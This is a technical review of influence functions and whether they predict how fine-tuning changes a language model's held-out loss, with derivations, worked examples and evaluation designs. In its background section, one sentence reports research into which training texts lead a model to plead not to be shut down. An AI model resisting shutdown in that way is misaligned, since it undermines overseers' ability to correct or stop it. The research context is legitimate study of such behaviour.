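# Do Influence Functions Predict How Fine-Tuning Changes Held-Out Loss?

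## Background: fine-tuning, held-out loss and influence functions

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples were given slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find data points with too much effect on an average or a regression. Machine learning researchers now apply it to neural networks, especially large language models, mostly to trace a model's output to the training texts that influenced it. A more demanding use is to predict how fine-tuning will change a model's held-out loss. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of texts, and held-out loss measures how well the model predicts texts not used in the fine-tuning.

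### Negative log-likelihood and fine-tuning

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every candidate for the next token. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, and certainty costs nothing. To score a whole text, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, add up these costs. More often researchers take the average over the T tokens of the text:

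NLL = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

If a text has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, its summed NLL is 3.22 and its average NLL is 1.07. The distinction matters when texts differ in length, because a long text has a large sum even when the model predicts it well. Even a small change in the average can greatly change a long text's probability. A drop of 0.01 makes each token about 1% more probable on average, and a text of 1,000 tokens about 22,000 times more probable.

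Training also lowers the NLL, often under the name cross-entropy loss. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Sasoglu and Montanari, 2026) describes the usual two stages, pretraining on a large general dataset and then fine-tuning on data for a specific task. Fine-tuning begins from a checkpoint, the saved parameters of the pretrained model. At each step, the training program computes the loss on a small batch of the new examples and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The network's structure usually stays the same. Because the model uses the same parameters for every text, a step that lowers the loss on one text also changes the loss on others, sometimes down and sometimes up.

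*Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) illustrates both directions. The researchers fine-tuned a model for ten passes over a set of reasoning examples, then identified the test questions it newly got right and those it newly got wrong. They used influence functions, computed after the fine-tuning, to score which training examples had pushed the model towards each outcome. Whether an answer is right or wrong has no derivative, so they used the loss on the answer text instead. For the same reason, much of this field is about loss, even where the practical interest is in behaviour.

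Predicting the effect of fine-tuning is useful mostly because measuring it directly can take too many training runs. A developer who wants to know what each of 10,000 candidate examples contributes would need 10,000 extra runs, one without each example, and far more to test combinations. Jain and colleagues add that developers often have only a few samples of the kind of text they care about, so they need a way to choose training data that will help on those samples.

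Another reason to compute influence is to diagnose why a model behaves as it does. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) wanted to know, for instance, which training texts lead a model to plead not to be shut down. They computed influence only for pretrained models and listed the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning as future work, although the safety of an AI assistant depends heavily on its fine-tuning.

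### Deriving the influence function

The derivation uses the gradient and the Hessian of the loss. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of parameters. It describes the curvature of the loss, which is how the slope in one direction changes as the parameters move in another. For a model with a billion parameters, the gradient has a billion entries and the Hessian has a billion times a billion, which is too many to store, let alone invert. Practical methods therefore approximate the curvature.

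Write θ for the parameters, J(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples, m(θ) for the loss on one of those examples, and q(θ) for the loss on a query, meaning one held-out example. Suppose that training has found the θ that makes J as small as possible. Now give the chosen training example some extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

J(θ) + ε · m(θ)

Setting ε = 0 gives the original problem. Each training example already has weight 1/n in the average, so ε = −1/n removes it and ε = +1/n adds a second copy. Grosse and colleagues point out that the example can also be one that is not in the training set.

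Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the reweighted loss. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, which gives

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇m(θ(ε)) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient. This equation holds for every small ε. Its left side therefore stays at zero while ε varies, and the derivative of the left side with respect to ε must be zero too. Taking that derivative at ε = 0 yields

H · dθ/dε + ∇m = 0

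Here H is the Hessian of J. The term ∇m is the push that the extra weight exerts on the parameters, and H · dθ/dε is the slope of J that builds up as the parameters give way. They move until the two cancel. Solving for the movement gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇m

The last step goes from parameters to the query. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes at the rate of its own gradient times the movement of the parameters:

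influence score = dq/dε = −∇qᵀ H⁻¹ ∇m

The classical influence function is minus the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. A negative score means that giving the training example more weight lowers the query's loss. Multiplying the score by −1/n, where n is the number of training examples, predicts how removing the example would change that loss.

The inverse Hessian adjusts for how steeply J curves in each direction. Where J curves steeply, a push moves the parameters only a little, because any movement quickly raises the loss on the other training examples. The same push moves them much further in a flat direction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, tested the formula without the inverse Hessian on a simple classifier trained to tell images of the digit 1 from images of the digit 7. Every training image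 with the same label as the test image then looked helpful, although many of them were harmful according to the full formula.

The order of multiplication is also why the method takes less computation than retraining. One computes the product of the query gradient and the inverse Hessian once per query, and each training example then requires only its own gradient and an inner product.

Published formulas differ in sign and scale, which causes confusion when comparing scores. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) omits the minus sign because it measures the effect of reducing a training example's weight. Kreer and colleagues keep the minus sign but sum the training loss where others average it. This makes their scores n times smaller, but removing an example changes its weight by −1 instead of −1/n, so the predicted change in loss is the same.

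### A worked example with four numbers

Suppose we fit a single number θ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 6, with loss ½(θ − x)² for each data point x. Up to a constant, this is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of x under a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and a language model's loss is also an NLL. The best fit is the mean, 3. What happens to the best fit if we remove 6?

The average loss has slope θ − 3, so its curvature H is 1. The loss on the data point 6 has slope θ − 6, which is −3 at the fitted value θ = 3. The formula therefore gives dθ/dε = 3. This agrees with the textbook chapter *Functional Delta Method*, where the influence of a point on a mean is the point minus the mean. Removing the point corresponds to ε = −¼, so the predicted shift is −0.75. The mean of the remaining points, 1, 2 and 3, is 2, so the actual shift is −1.

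The loss on a held-out point at 2 has slope 3 − 2 = 1 at the fitted value. The influence score of the data point 6 is therefore +3, which means that giving 6 slightly more weight raises the held-out loss. The predicted change in held-out loss from removing 6 is 3 × (−¼) = −0.75. The loss actually falls from 0.5 to 0, a change of −0.5.

There are two errors, and a table separates them by listing the change in held-out loss for each combination of shift and loss curve.

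| | Held-out loss treated as a straight line | Held-out loss as it really curves |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted shift (−0.75) | −0.75 | −0.47 |
| Real shift (−1) | −1 | −0.5 |

One error is to treat a finite step as infinitesimal. The rate of 3 is correct only while the point at 6 has its full weight. As that weight is removed, the total curvature falls, so each further reduction moves the fit more, and the rate rises from 3 to 5.33. The other error is to treat a curved held-out loss as straight. The formula uses the slope of 1 at θ = 3 for the whole step, but the slope falls to zero by the time θ reaches 2.

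Here the errors have opposite signs and happen to partly cancel. For a held-out point at 3, the query gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no change, but the actual loss rises by 0.5.

The size of these errors depends on how much of the data changes. With 1,000 data points instead of four, the predicted shift from removing one point is off by only about 0.1%. But if a quarter of the data is removed, the real shift is again a third larger than the predicted one, however many points there are. This matters because fine-tuning seldom adds or removes a single example.

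### From robust statistics to neural networks

The name "influence function" comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used the first derivative of an estimator to study its robustness. The mean is not robust, because a single point far enough away can move it any distance. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far the estimate moves when one observation is dropped and the regression is refitted. He showed that linear regression doesn't require the refitting, because an exact formula corrects the derivative's prediction to account for removing the whole observation. For the four numbers above, the formula divides the predicted shift of −0.75 by 1 − ¼, which gives the true shift of −1. Neural networks have no such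 exact formula. Koh and Liang brought the derivative version to modern machine learning in 2017, using numerical methods that avoid forming the Hessian, and compared its predictions with the results of retraining.

### Three assumptions that fine-tuning breaks

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a unique minimum, that training has reached it, and that the change in weight is small. Fine-tuned neural networks break all three assumptions, but the formula does well where they hold. Koh and Liang tested it on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single lowest point, using 55,000 images of handwritten digits. The scores closely matched the changes in test loss measured after removing an image and retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found the same close agreement for logistic regression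 on two medical datasets.

Influence functions assume that the training loss has a unique minimum. But a network with more parameters than training examples can fit its data equally well in many ways, and where training ends depends on where it began. The Hessian is zero along directions that don't change the fit, so it has no inverse. Fine-tuning a model with billions of parameters on a few thousand examples is close to the worst case. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian. This makes the Hessian invertible but changes what the formula predicts.

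Bae and colleagues tested how accurately influence functions predict changes in test loss, using five small image classifiers trained from scratch. For each network, they computed influence scores after training, then trained again without one randomly chosen training example, repeating this for twenty examples. When they retrained from the original starting parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 across the five networks. When they continued from the trained parameters, it ranged from −0.28 to 0.51. With only twenty deletions per network, seven of these ten correlations are small enough to have arisen by chance.

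Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss for an image network. They computed the scores after training, then removed examples and continued training from the trained parameters. But the network had just 2,616 parameters, and they tested the 100 examples with the largest predicted influence on a single test image. Random examples are a harder test because their true effects are tiny and hard to distinguish from other variation.

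The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) gives some reason to hope that influence functions work for fine-tuning. It notes that they resemble fine-tuning near the final parameters more than they resemble retraining from scratch. However, Bae and colleagues found weak results for continued training, which suggests that this resemblance is not enough by itself.

**Training run to convergence.** The derivation started from a slope of exactly zero, but developers usually stop training before that point, to save money or to keep the model from memorising its data. Koh and Liang trained their image network for 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. If a model stopped early is trained further with an example removed, its loss also changes because of the extra training, and that change can be much larger than the effect of removing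 the example. Bae and colleagues found that unfinished training was the largest source of error in the one language model they tested, a two-layer network trained from scratch for ten passes over newspaper text. They computed the scores after training.

Li, Zhao and colleagues report in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions perform poorly on large models in most settings. They say one cause is uncertain convergence during fine-tuning.

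The problem is worse for forecasts made before fine-tuning begins. The slope of the fine-tuning loss cannot be zero at the pretrained checkpoint, because if it were, fine-tuning would not change the model.

**A small change.** Researchers disagree about how much error this assumption causes. Basu, Pope and Feizi attribute much of the error in influence functions to it in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They trained small classifiers on flower measurements, without fine-tuning, and computed the scores after training. The straight-line approximation was poor unless training included a penalty on large parameters. Bae and colleagues disagree, at least for the removal of one example. In most of their networks, the error from the straight-line approximation was at least ten times smaller than the errors from multiple minima, damping and unfinished training. Their analysis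 seems more convincing because they measured each source of error separately.

The straight-line approximation may still be inaccurate for fine-tuning. When Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of a small image classifier's training data, the approximation's error rose sharply. Fine-tuning raises every example in the new dataset from no weight to full weight in a single run, often over several passes.

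## Deciding what change in training is to be predicted

"The effect of fine-tuning" can mean at least five different quantities, and an estimate that predicts one of them well may predict another poorly. In the formulas below, D is a fine-tuning set of n examples, θ₀ is the pretrained checkpoint, θ(D) is the parameters after fine-tuning on D, and q is the loss on a query, as before.

### Five quantities and their formulas

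Most of the theory concerns the leave-one-out effect. Researchers remove one training example m, fine-tune again from start to end, and compare the query's loss:

q(θ(D without m)) − q(θ(D))

The classical influence function approximates this difference as −1/n times the influence score.

A larger change in the data is easier to measure. Researchers therefore also train on a random subset S, such as half of D, and predict the resulting loss q(θ(S)). The usual prediction adds up the scores of the examples left out:

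q(θ(S)) ≈ q(θ(D)) − (1/n) · Σ score(m), summed over every m not in S

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes an attribution method as a function that takes a query and a training set and returns a score for each training example. Summing the scores of the examples in a subset gives a prediction of the model's output on the query after training on that subset. This assumes that the effects of separate examples add. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well these predictions rank the subsets by the actual outputs.

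It is also possible to keep one recorded run fixed, with all its batches in their original order, and leave m out of a single update. If the run has T steps, θ_T is its final parameters and θ′_T is the final parameters of the altered run, the quantity is

q(θ′_T) − q(θ_T)

An example that the model sees in three passes over the data has three such effects, which for small changes add up to the effect of deleting the example from the whole run. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted the effects of single-step removals after fine-tuning Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model, with rank correlations from 0.28 to 0.67 depending on the learning rate.

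A developer with a finished model may instead want to know what new data would do to it. Here the comparison is between the model before and after a little training on a new example m. For one gradient step with learning rate η, the change is approximately

−η · ∇qᵀ∇m

Gradient similarity (GradSim) is an influence estimate of this kind that takes the inner product of two gradients and ignores curvature. Swapping the query and the training example doesn't change the result, so GradSim predicts that each helps the other equally. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) measured such effects directly by fine-tuning on one sample at a time. The effects were roughly symmetrical for image networks trained on pictures of clothing and fine-tuned on handwritten digits. The researchers called the results for large language models disappointing and suggested that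 popular models may be severely limited in learning the right things from fine-tuning.

Finally, there is the total change from before to after fine-tuning:

q(θ_T) − q(θ₀)

One can approximate it by treating the query's loss as a straight line within each step and adding up the steps. *Optimsyn* (2026) uses this approximation to score single training examples. If each step uses one example m_t and plain gradient descent, summing over all steps gives

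q(θ_T) − q(θ₀) ≈ −Σ η_t · ∇q(θ_t)ᵀ∇m_t(θ_t)

### Most tests compare two trained models

Of these five quantities, only the total change involves the loss of the pretrained model. Leave-one-out, random subsets and single-step removal all compare models that have been through nearly the same training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) likewise defines the aim of predictive data attribution as estimating how a metric such as held-out loss would have differed if the same model had learned from a different dataset. Sindlinger and colleagues also compared training sets, by training GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of pretraining data to check whether high-influence examples were relevant to the output.

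A method can do perfectly on such comparisons without indicating whether fine-tuning raised or lowered the held-out loss. Take the earlier example of fitting one number to the data 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a held-out point at 2. The influence scores at the fitted value of 3 are −2, −1, 0 and +3, regardless of where the number started. But the held-out loss falls from 2 to 0.5 if the number started at 0, and rises from 0 to 0.5 if it started at 2.

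Classical influence scores also add up to zero over the whole fine-tuning set at any minimum of the average training loss, because the gradients of the training examples cancel there. Their sum therefore can't recover the total change in held-out loss. If training stopped early, the sum is usually not zero, but it then describes the effect of further training.

A high correlation across fine-tuning sets is evidence that a method can help choose between datasets, but not that it can predict whether fine-tuning on any of them will damage a model's performance on, say, medical text. Testing that also requires the pretrained model's loss.

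### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues, whose retraining tests gave weak correlations, also identified something that the same scores predict well. They named it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Start from the trained parameters θˢ and find the θ that minimises a sum of three terms:

(1/n) · Σ D_i(θ, θˢ) + ε · m(θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on its training data. D_i is a Bregman divergence that is zero when the output on training example i is unchanged and grows as the output moves away from its original value. When the loss is NLL, including this term is equivalent to training on the old model's predicted probabilities instead of the real next tokens.

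The second term is the loss on the example of interest. Setting ε = −1/n imitates removing that example, since minimising the sum then pushes its loss up. The last term penalises distance from the trained parameters, and λ is the damping constant.

When ε is zero, θˢ minimises this sum even if training stopped early, so there is no need to assume that training converged or that the minimum is unique. The derivative of the minimising θ with respect to ε, at ε = 0, is the damped influence function with a standard approximation in place of the Hessian.

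Bae and colleagues looked for the source of the gap between influence functions and retraining by turning one into the other in five stages and measuring how far the network's outputs on the training data moved at each stage. They trained all the networks from scratch and computed the influence scores afterwards. The table gives the average distances for an image network and for their only language model.

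| Part of the gap | What changes at this stage | Image network (ResNet-20, digits) | Two-layer language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining begins from the trained parameters instead of the original starting point | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | A penalty keeps the parameters close to the trained ones | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | The model's own predictions replace the real labels | 4.94 | 61.7 |
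| Linearisation error | A straight-line approximation replaces the full response | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | An approximate calculation replaces the exact inverse | 0.002 | 3.3 |

Three large gaps separate leave-one-out retraining from the PBRF: the warm-start gap, caused by multiple minima; the proximity gap, caused by damping; and the non-convergence gap, caused by unfinished training. Only the two small errors separate the PBRF from the influence function. In five image networks, the correlation between the predicted changes in test loss and those under the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. The difference in size between the gaps and the errors is less clear in the language model, where the linearisation error was only 6 to 12 times smaller than each of the three large gaps.

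### Is the PBRF worth predicting?

One objection to the PBRF is that it doesn't answer the developer's question, which is how a model would behave if it had never seen a text. The PBRF describes a model that has already learned the text and then has its loss on that text pushed up, while penalties preserve everything else, including other things the text helped the model learn. The high correlations between influence functions and the PBRF also don't show that influence functions predict the results of real training. The influence function is the derivative of the PBRF, so agreement between them confirms only the linear approximation and the numerical method.

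Grosse and colleagues accepted part of this. They evaluated their estimates for large pretrained models against the PBRF, but said they did not address how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they cared about. They expected it to miss large reorganisations inside a model.

Bae and colleagues reply that many uses don't require exact leave-one-out predictions. They gave random labels to 10% of the training images in a digit dataset, then ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF ranking found more than 80% of the wrong labels, and the influence function gave similar results. Finding bad labels is useful, but it is a very different task from predicting held-out loss.

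Another of their experiments, which involves no penalties, gives a better reply. They continued training twice, once with the full dataset and once with an example removed, and used the difference between the two sets of parameters. This cancels the effect of training for longer. Across four small networks, none of them language models, the correlation with influence scores was between 0.52 and 0.92. Without the cancellation, it was between 0.05 and 0.44. So influence functions can be informative about real training if the measurement includes a proper control run.

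Influence functions have also successfully predicted one result about language models. Grosse and colleagues computed influence for pretrained models and found that a training text had almost no influence when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the query. Other researchers later fine-tuned models on statements of the form "A is B" and found that the models did not learn "B is A". This agreement supports a rough qualitative claim, but it does not show that the size of a predicted change in loss is right.

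Some recent work adopts the narrower reading. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studies how language models learn grammar, interprets an influence score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a forecast of how retraining without that sentence would change the model.

For fine-tuning, how serious the objection is depends on the quantity being predicted. With a positive ε, the PBRF describes a finished model that learns a new example while staying close to its old predictions and parameters. This matches brief, cautious fine-tuning reasonably well, but it poorly describes leaving an example out of a long run.

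### Predicting a distribution of trained models

Perhaps the fault lies partly with leave-one-out retraining as a standard. Training twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the order of the data and other details are random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat each run as one draw from a distribution of possible trained models. The quantity to predict is the shift in that distribution when the training data change. The simplest version is a shift in the average loss:

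E[q(θ(D without m))] − E[q(θ(D))]

where E is the average over random seeds. One can also predict the change in the variance, or in the whole distribution of losses.

The average can miss important effects. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another barely shifted the average but made the trained models disagree much more. The researchers also used influence functions to find handwritten digits whose removal would make a network's output vary less from run to run, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

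To predict the distribution of losses without retraining on the altered data, one can train several models on the full dataset, compute influence scores for each, and shift each model's loss by the predicted amount. The shifted losses form the predicted distribution. In a test of this method, a small network was trained from scratch to predict the strength of concrete, and influence was computed with an unrolled estimate, which differentiates through the recorded steps of a training run. The predicted distribution was closer than the original, unshifted one to the distribution from actual retraining.

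A low leave-one-out correlation can therefore be due to noise between training runs rather than a poor influence estimate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Suppose the final loss has a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds, and removing an example changes the average loss by 0.0001. Even a perfect estimate of that average change would have almost no correlation with the result of a single retraining. Detecting the change at two standard errors would take about 80,000 independent runs with the example and 80,000 without it.

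But noise probably does not fully explain the results of Bae and colleagues. They retrained from the same starting parameters and kept the same data order for two-thirds of the run, which removes much of the randomness, although small differences can still grow. The correlations also rose sharply when they cancelled a systematic error, the effect of longer training.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also justify the influence function in a new way. They prove that the unrolled estimate approaches the influence function if training goes on for long enough with a shrinking learning rate and settles in a local minimum. The proof doesn't require a single minimum, but the unrolled estimate keeps a component along directions in which the training loss is flat, and this component depends on the history of the run. In the concrete network, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9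 late in training. Fine-tuning runs are often short, so they may not last long enough for the proof to apply.

### Forecast or reconstruction

An influence score also depends on the checkpoint used to compute it. A score computed from the model before fine-tuning is a forecast because it uses only information available before the run, whereas a score computed from the fine-tuned model is a reconstruction that uses the run's outcome to estimate what each example contributed.

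The two can differ even on whether an example helps. In the four-number example, suppose θ is 0 before the fit. A forecast made then gives the data point 6 a score of −12, the most helpful of the four, because it pulls θ most strongly towards the held-out point at 2. After the fit, θ is 3 and the score of 6 is +3, the most harmful of the four. Both calculations are correct. A little training on 6 alone would lower the original model's held-out loss, but with the other three points in the dataset, 6 pulls the fit too far.

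The forecast also gets the size of the total change wrong. The slope of the held-out loss at θ = 0 is −2, and the fit moves θ by 3, so a straight line predicts a fall of 6. The loss starts at only 2 and actually falls by 1.5.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, similarly distinguish examples that a model has not yet seen from those it has already trained on. An unseen example has a current weight of 0, so its score describes the effect of introducing it. An example the model has already trained on has a weight of 1, so its score describes the effect of changing that weight.

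A developer deciding what to include in a planned run needs a forecast. A reconstruction is better suited to explaining a finished model, though it may also help to choose data for a later run. The tests by Bae, Mlodozeniec and Deng and their colleagues are all reconstructions, so good results don't show that the same formula would have worked before training.

### How influence changes during training

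Lee and colleagues give evidence that influence scores can change greatly during training, at least when a model learns from scratch, so the choice of checkpoint may matter. They mostly used the Bayesian influence function (BIF), which is minus the covariance between a training example's loss and a query's loss over a distribution of parameters near a checkpoint.

Their clearest experiment used a tiny two-layer network and eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network was trained to match each object to its features. It first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Early on, the dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow, since both are animals. Later, while the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example hindered its learning about the sparrow.

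Lee and colleagues found this pattern in the BIF, in a mathematical derivation of the influence, and in the losses of a network trained without the dog. The agreement between the BIF and retraining partly reflects selection, because they showed the results for the sampling settings that correlated best with retraining. This selection doesn't affect the derivation or the retraining results.

They also removed the dog for just 100 passes over the data, starting at different times. Removing it around pass 6,000 helped the network learn about the cat the most, and removing it around pass 3,000 did the most harm. These times matched the peaks in the influence score.

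Their theory explains why influence might peak when a model learns something new. During such a transition, the distribution of parameters divides between an old solution, with probability p, and a new one, with probability 1 − p. This adds the following term to the BIF:

−p(1 − p) · (difference in the training example's average loss) · (difference in the query's average loss)

where each difference is between the two solutions. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the two are equally likely, and the whole term is largest for examples on which they disagree most. It is negative if the new solution improves both losses, and positive if it improves one and worsens the other.

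The researchers found similar changes in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, using checkpoints saved during pretraining. The estimated influence of opening and closing brackets on each other was helpful very early in training but soon became harmful as the model learned to tell them apart. They did not retrain the model in this experiment, so it shows only that the estimates changed.

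An intervention on a language model with 3 million parameters provides a more direct test. The researchers trained it from scratch and multiplied the loss on repeated patterns by four, for 500 steps at a time, to see when this would speed up the formation of induction heads, parts of a model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. In the ordinary run, these formed at around step 7,000. Adding the extra weight during the first 1,500 steps delayed or prevented them, and adding it between steps 2,000 and 2,500 made little difference. Adding it between steps 4,000 and 5,500 made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000.

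The estimate from the ordinary run indicated which periods would be favourable. However, each period had only one run, and the outcome was a measure of the model's internal structure, not held-out loss.

Influence functions also become less predictive as training continues. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) show that this happens even without randomness, because the parameters of the original and altered runs drift apart. They illustrate this with BERT, a language model, and ResNet, an image network. But they also corrected models' mistakes by first identifying influential examples and then fine-tuning on them for only a few steps. Forecasts therefore seem most promising over short runs.

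None of this shows how often influence changes sign during ordinary fine-tuning. A pretrained model has already been through the early transitions that Lee and colleagues studied, and fine-tuning is usually much shorter. Someone running a comparison can check by computing the scores at the start, middle and end of one fine-tuning run. If the rankings differ greatly, scores from a single checkpoint are unlikely to predict the final loss well.

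### Matching the estimate to the measurement

| Quantity to predict | Matching estimate | Matching measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one example | Influence score from the fine-tuned model, times −1/n | Fine-tune with and without the example, with many seeds, and compare average losses |
| Loss after training on a random subset | Sum of the scores of the examples left out, times −1/n | Fine-tune on many random subsets and record each loss |
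| Effect of removing an example from one step | Unrolled estimate for that step | Replay the recorded run without the example at that step |
| Effect of adding new data to a finished model | GradSim or damped influence score at the finished model | Train the finished model briefly on the new data |
| Total change from fine-tuning | Sum of the first-order changes over the steps of the run | Subtract the pretrained model's loss from the fine-tuned model's loss |
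| Shift in the distribution of trained models | Scores from several separately trained models | Compare the spread of losses over many runs on each dataset |

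## Measuring the real change in loss and scoring the prediction

Most published tests of influence estimates check how well they predict the loss after training on random subsets of the data. Researchers can then use one set of retrained models to test the scores of all the training examples together, whereas removing examples one at a time requires new runs for each. For fine-tuning, the procedure has six steps.

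1. Fix the base checkpoint and the training recipe: optimizer, learning rate schedule, batch size and number of passes over the data.
2. Draw M random subsets of the fine-tuning set D, all of the same size, and save the list of examples in each.
3. Fine-tune the base checkpoint on each subset, once or with several random seeds. Do the same with the whole of D.
4. Record the NLL of every query under every fine-tuned model.
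5. Subtract a reference from each measurement, such as the query's loss after fine-tuning on all of D.
6. For each subset and query, add up the influence scores of the examples left out, multiply by −1/n, and compare this predicted change with the measured one.

The fine-tuning setup needs to be described in more detail than papers usually give. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for computing influence, repeats an earlier experiment that fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. The developers had to choose the batch size themselves because the original paper did not state it. They also chose their own value for an optimizer constant that they describe as sensitive.

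The number of training steps can also confound the comparison. One pass over half the data takes half as many steps as one pass over all of it. This does not matter when comparing subsets of equal size with each other, but a comparison with the model fine-tuned on all of D then mixes the effect of less data with the effect of less training. Keeping the number of steps constant avoids this, but it means training on each remaining example more often.

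A forecast uses influence scores computed from the base checkpoint, while a reconstruction uses scores computed from the model fine-tuned on all of D. Every estimate is tested against the same measured losses, so *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)*, from the documentation of quanda, a library for such tests, recommends computing the retrained models' outputs once and storing them.

### Which reference to subtract

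The sum in step 6 predicts how the loss differs from that of a model fine-tuned on all of D, so that model's loss is the right baseline. If the baseline comes from a single run, random variation in that run shifts every measured change for the query, so averaging the baseline over several runs is worthwhile.

Subtracting the pretrained model's loss instead gives the total change from fine-tuning. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reverses the sign of this difference, so that positive numbers mean improvement, and predicts it from the length of pretraining rather than from influence scores. The researchers use the best test loss reached during fine-tuning, which they note makes the difference always positive. Testing whether fine-tuning does damage requires a stopping point that is fixed in advance or chosen using other data.

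Some papers add up the scores of the examples kept, not those left out. For a single query, the two predictions differ only by a constant:

−(1/n) · Σ score(m) over m not in S = (1/n) · Σ score(m) over m in S − (1/n) · Σ score(m) over all m in D

The last term is the same for every subset, so the choice doesn't affect a correlation across subsets. It does affect the size of the predicted change and any comparison between queries.

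### How much data to keep, and how many runs to make

Researchers usually keep half the data. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the LDS and tested it with 100 random halves. The dattri library also keeps half by default, according to its *Benchmark Functions* documentation.

There is a statistical reason for this choice. Suppose each example has a fixed effect on the query's loss, the effects add, and their standard deviation across examples is s. If the subsets contain a share α of the n examples, the loss varies between subsets with a standard deviation of about

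s · √(n · α · (1 − α))

This signal is largest at α = ½. With 10,000 examples, it is 50s when half are removed but only about 10s when 1% are removed. The smaller signal is harder to distinguish from seed noise, the random variation between training runs on the same data. Reducing that noise to the same proportion of the signal by averaging would take about 25 times as many runs per subset.

Removing half the data is also a severe test of a linear approximation. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, and trained an image network from scratch. They removed between 1% and 20% of the data, and their unrolled estimate, which is a reconstruction, became less accurate as they removed more. Scores from removing different shares of the data are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and method.

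The subsets should also be the same size. In Kreer and colleagues' general definition, each example enters a subset independently with a fixed probability. With 4,096 examples and a probability of one half, the subset size has a standard deviation of 32. An estimate could gain some correlation just because larger subsets tend to give lower losses and larger sums of scores.

How many seeds to use depends on whether the aim is to predict the average over training runs or the outcome of one particular run. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected squared error of a prediction p for a subset's loss q into two parts:

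E[(p − q)²] = (p − E[q])² + Var(q)

where E and Var are the mean and variance over seeds. No estimate based on the data alone can reduce the second part. Park and colleagues reduced it by training five models on each subset and averaging their outputs. Ilyas and Engstrom removed it by fixing all the randomness. They kept the batches in their original order and gave each removed example a weight of zero, so nothing else about the run changed.

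Fixing the randomness makes the effects much easier to measure, but the result may apply only to that run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. They saved checkpoints, removed blocks of text from the next 100 or so steps, and retrained from the same checkpoint. Unrolled estimates computed after the run closely predicted the measured changes. But the rankings of individual blocks hardly agreed when the researchers changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. So a developer who plans a fresh run should measure averages over several seeds, or at least check that the scores carry over to a second run.

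Park and colleagues suggest that 100 to 500 models, each trained on a subset, are enough when averaging over many queries. The *Bergson* experiment used 400 retraining runs and 50 queries. The table compares four designs. In all of them, the researchers computed the estimates after training.

| Study | Training | Subsets | Runs per subset | Measured quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | BERT fine-tuned; image networks from scratch | 100 random halves | 5, averaged | Log-odds of the correct answer |
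| Kreer and colleagues | Pythia-14M fine-tuned | 100 random halves | 1 | NLL averaged over tokens |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | GPT-2 and Gemma-2B fine-tuned; image network from scratch | 1% to 20% of data removed | 1, with randomness fixed | Loss |
| Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues | GPT-2-type models from scratch | 48 in each 100-step window of the larger model | 1, from the same checkpoint | NLL of the answer tokens |

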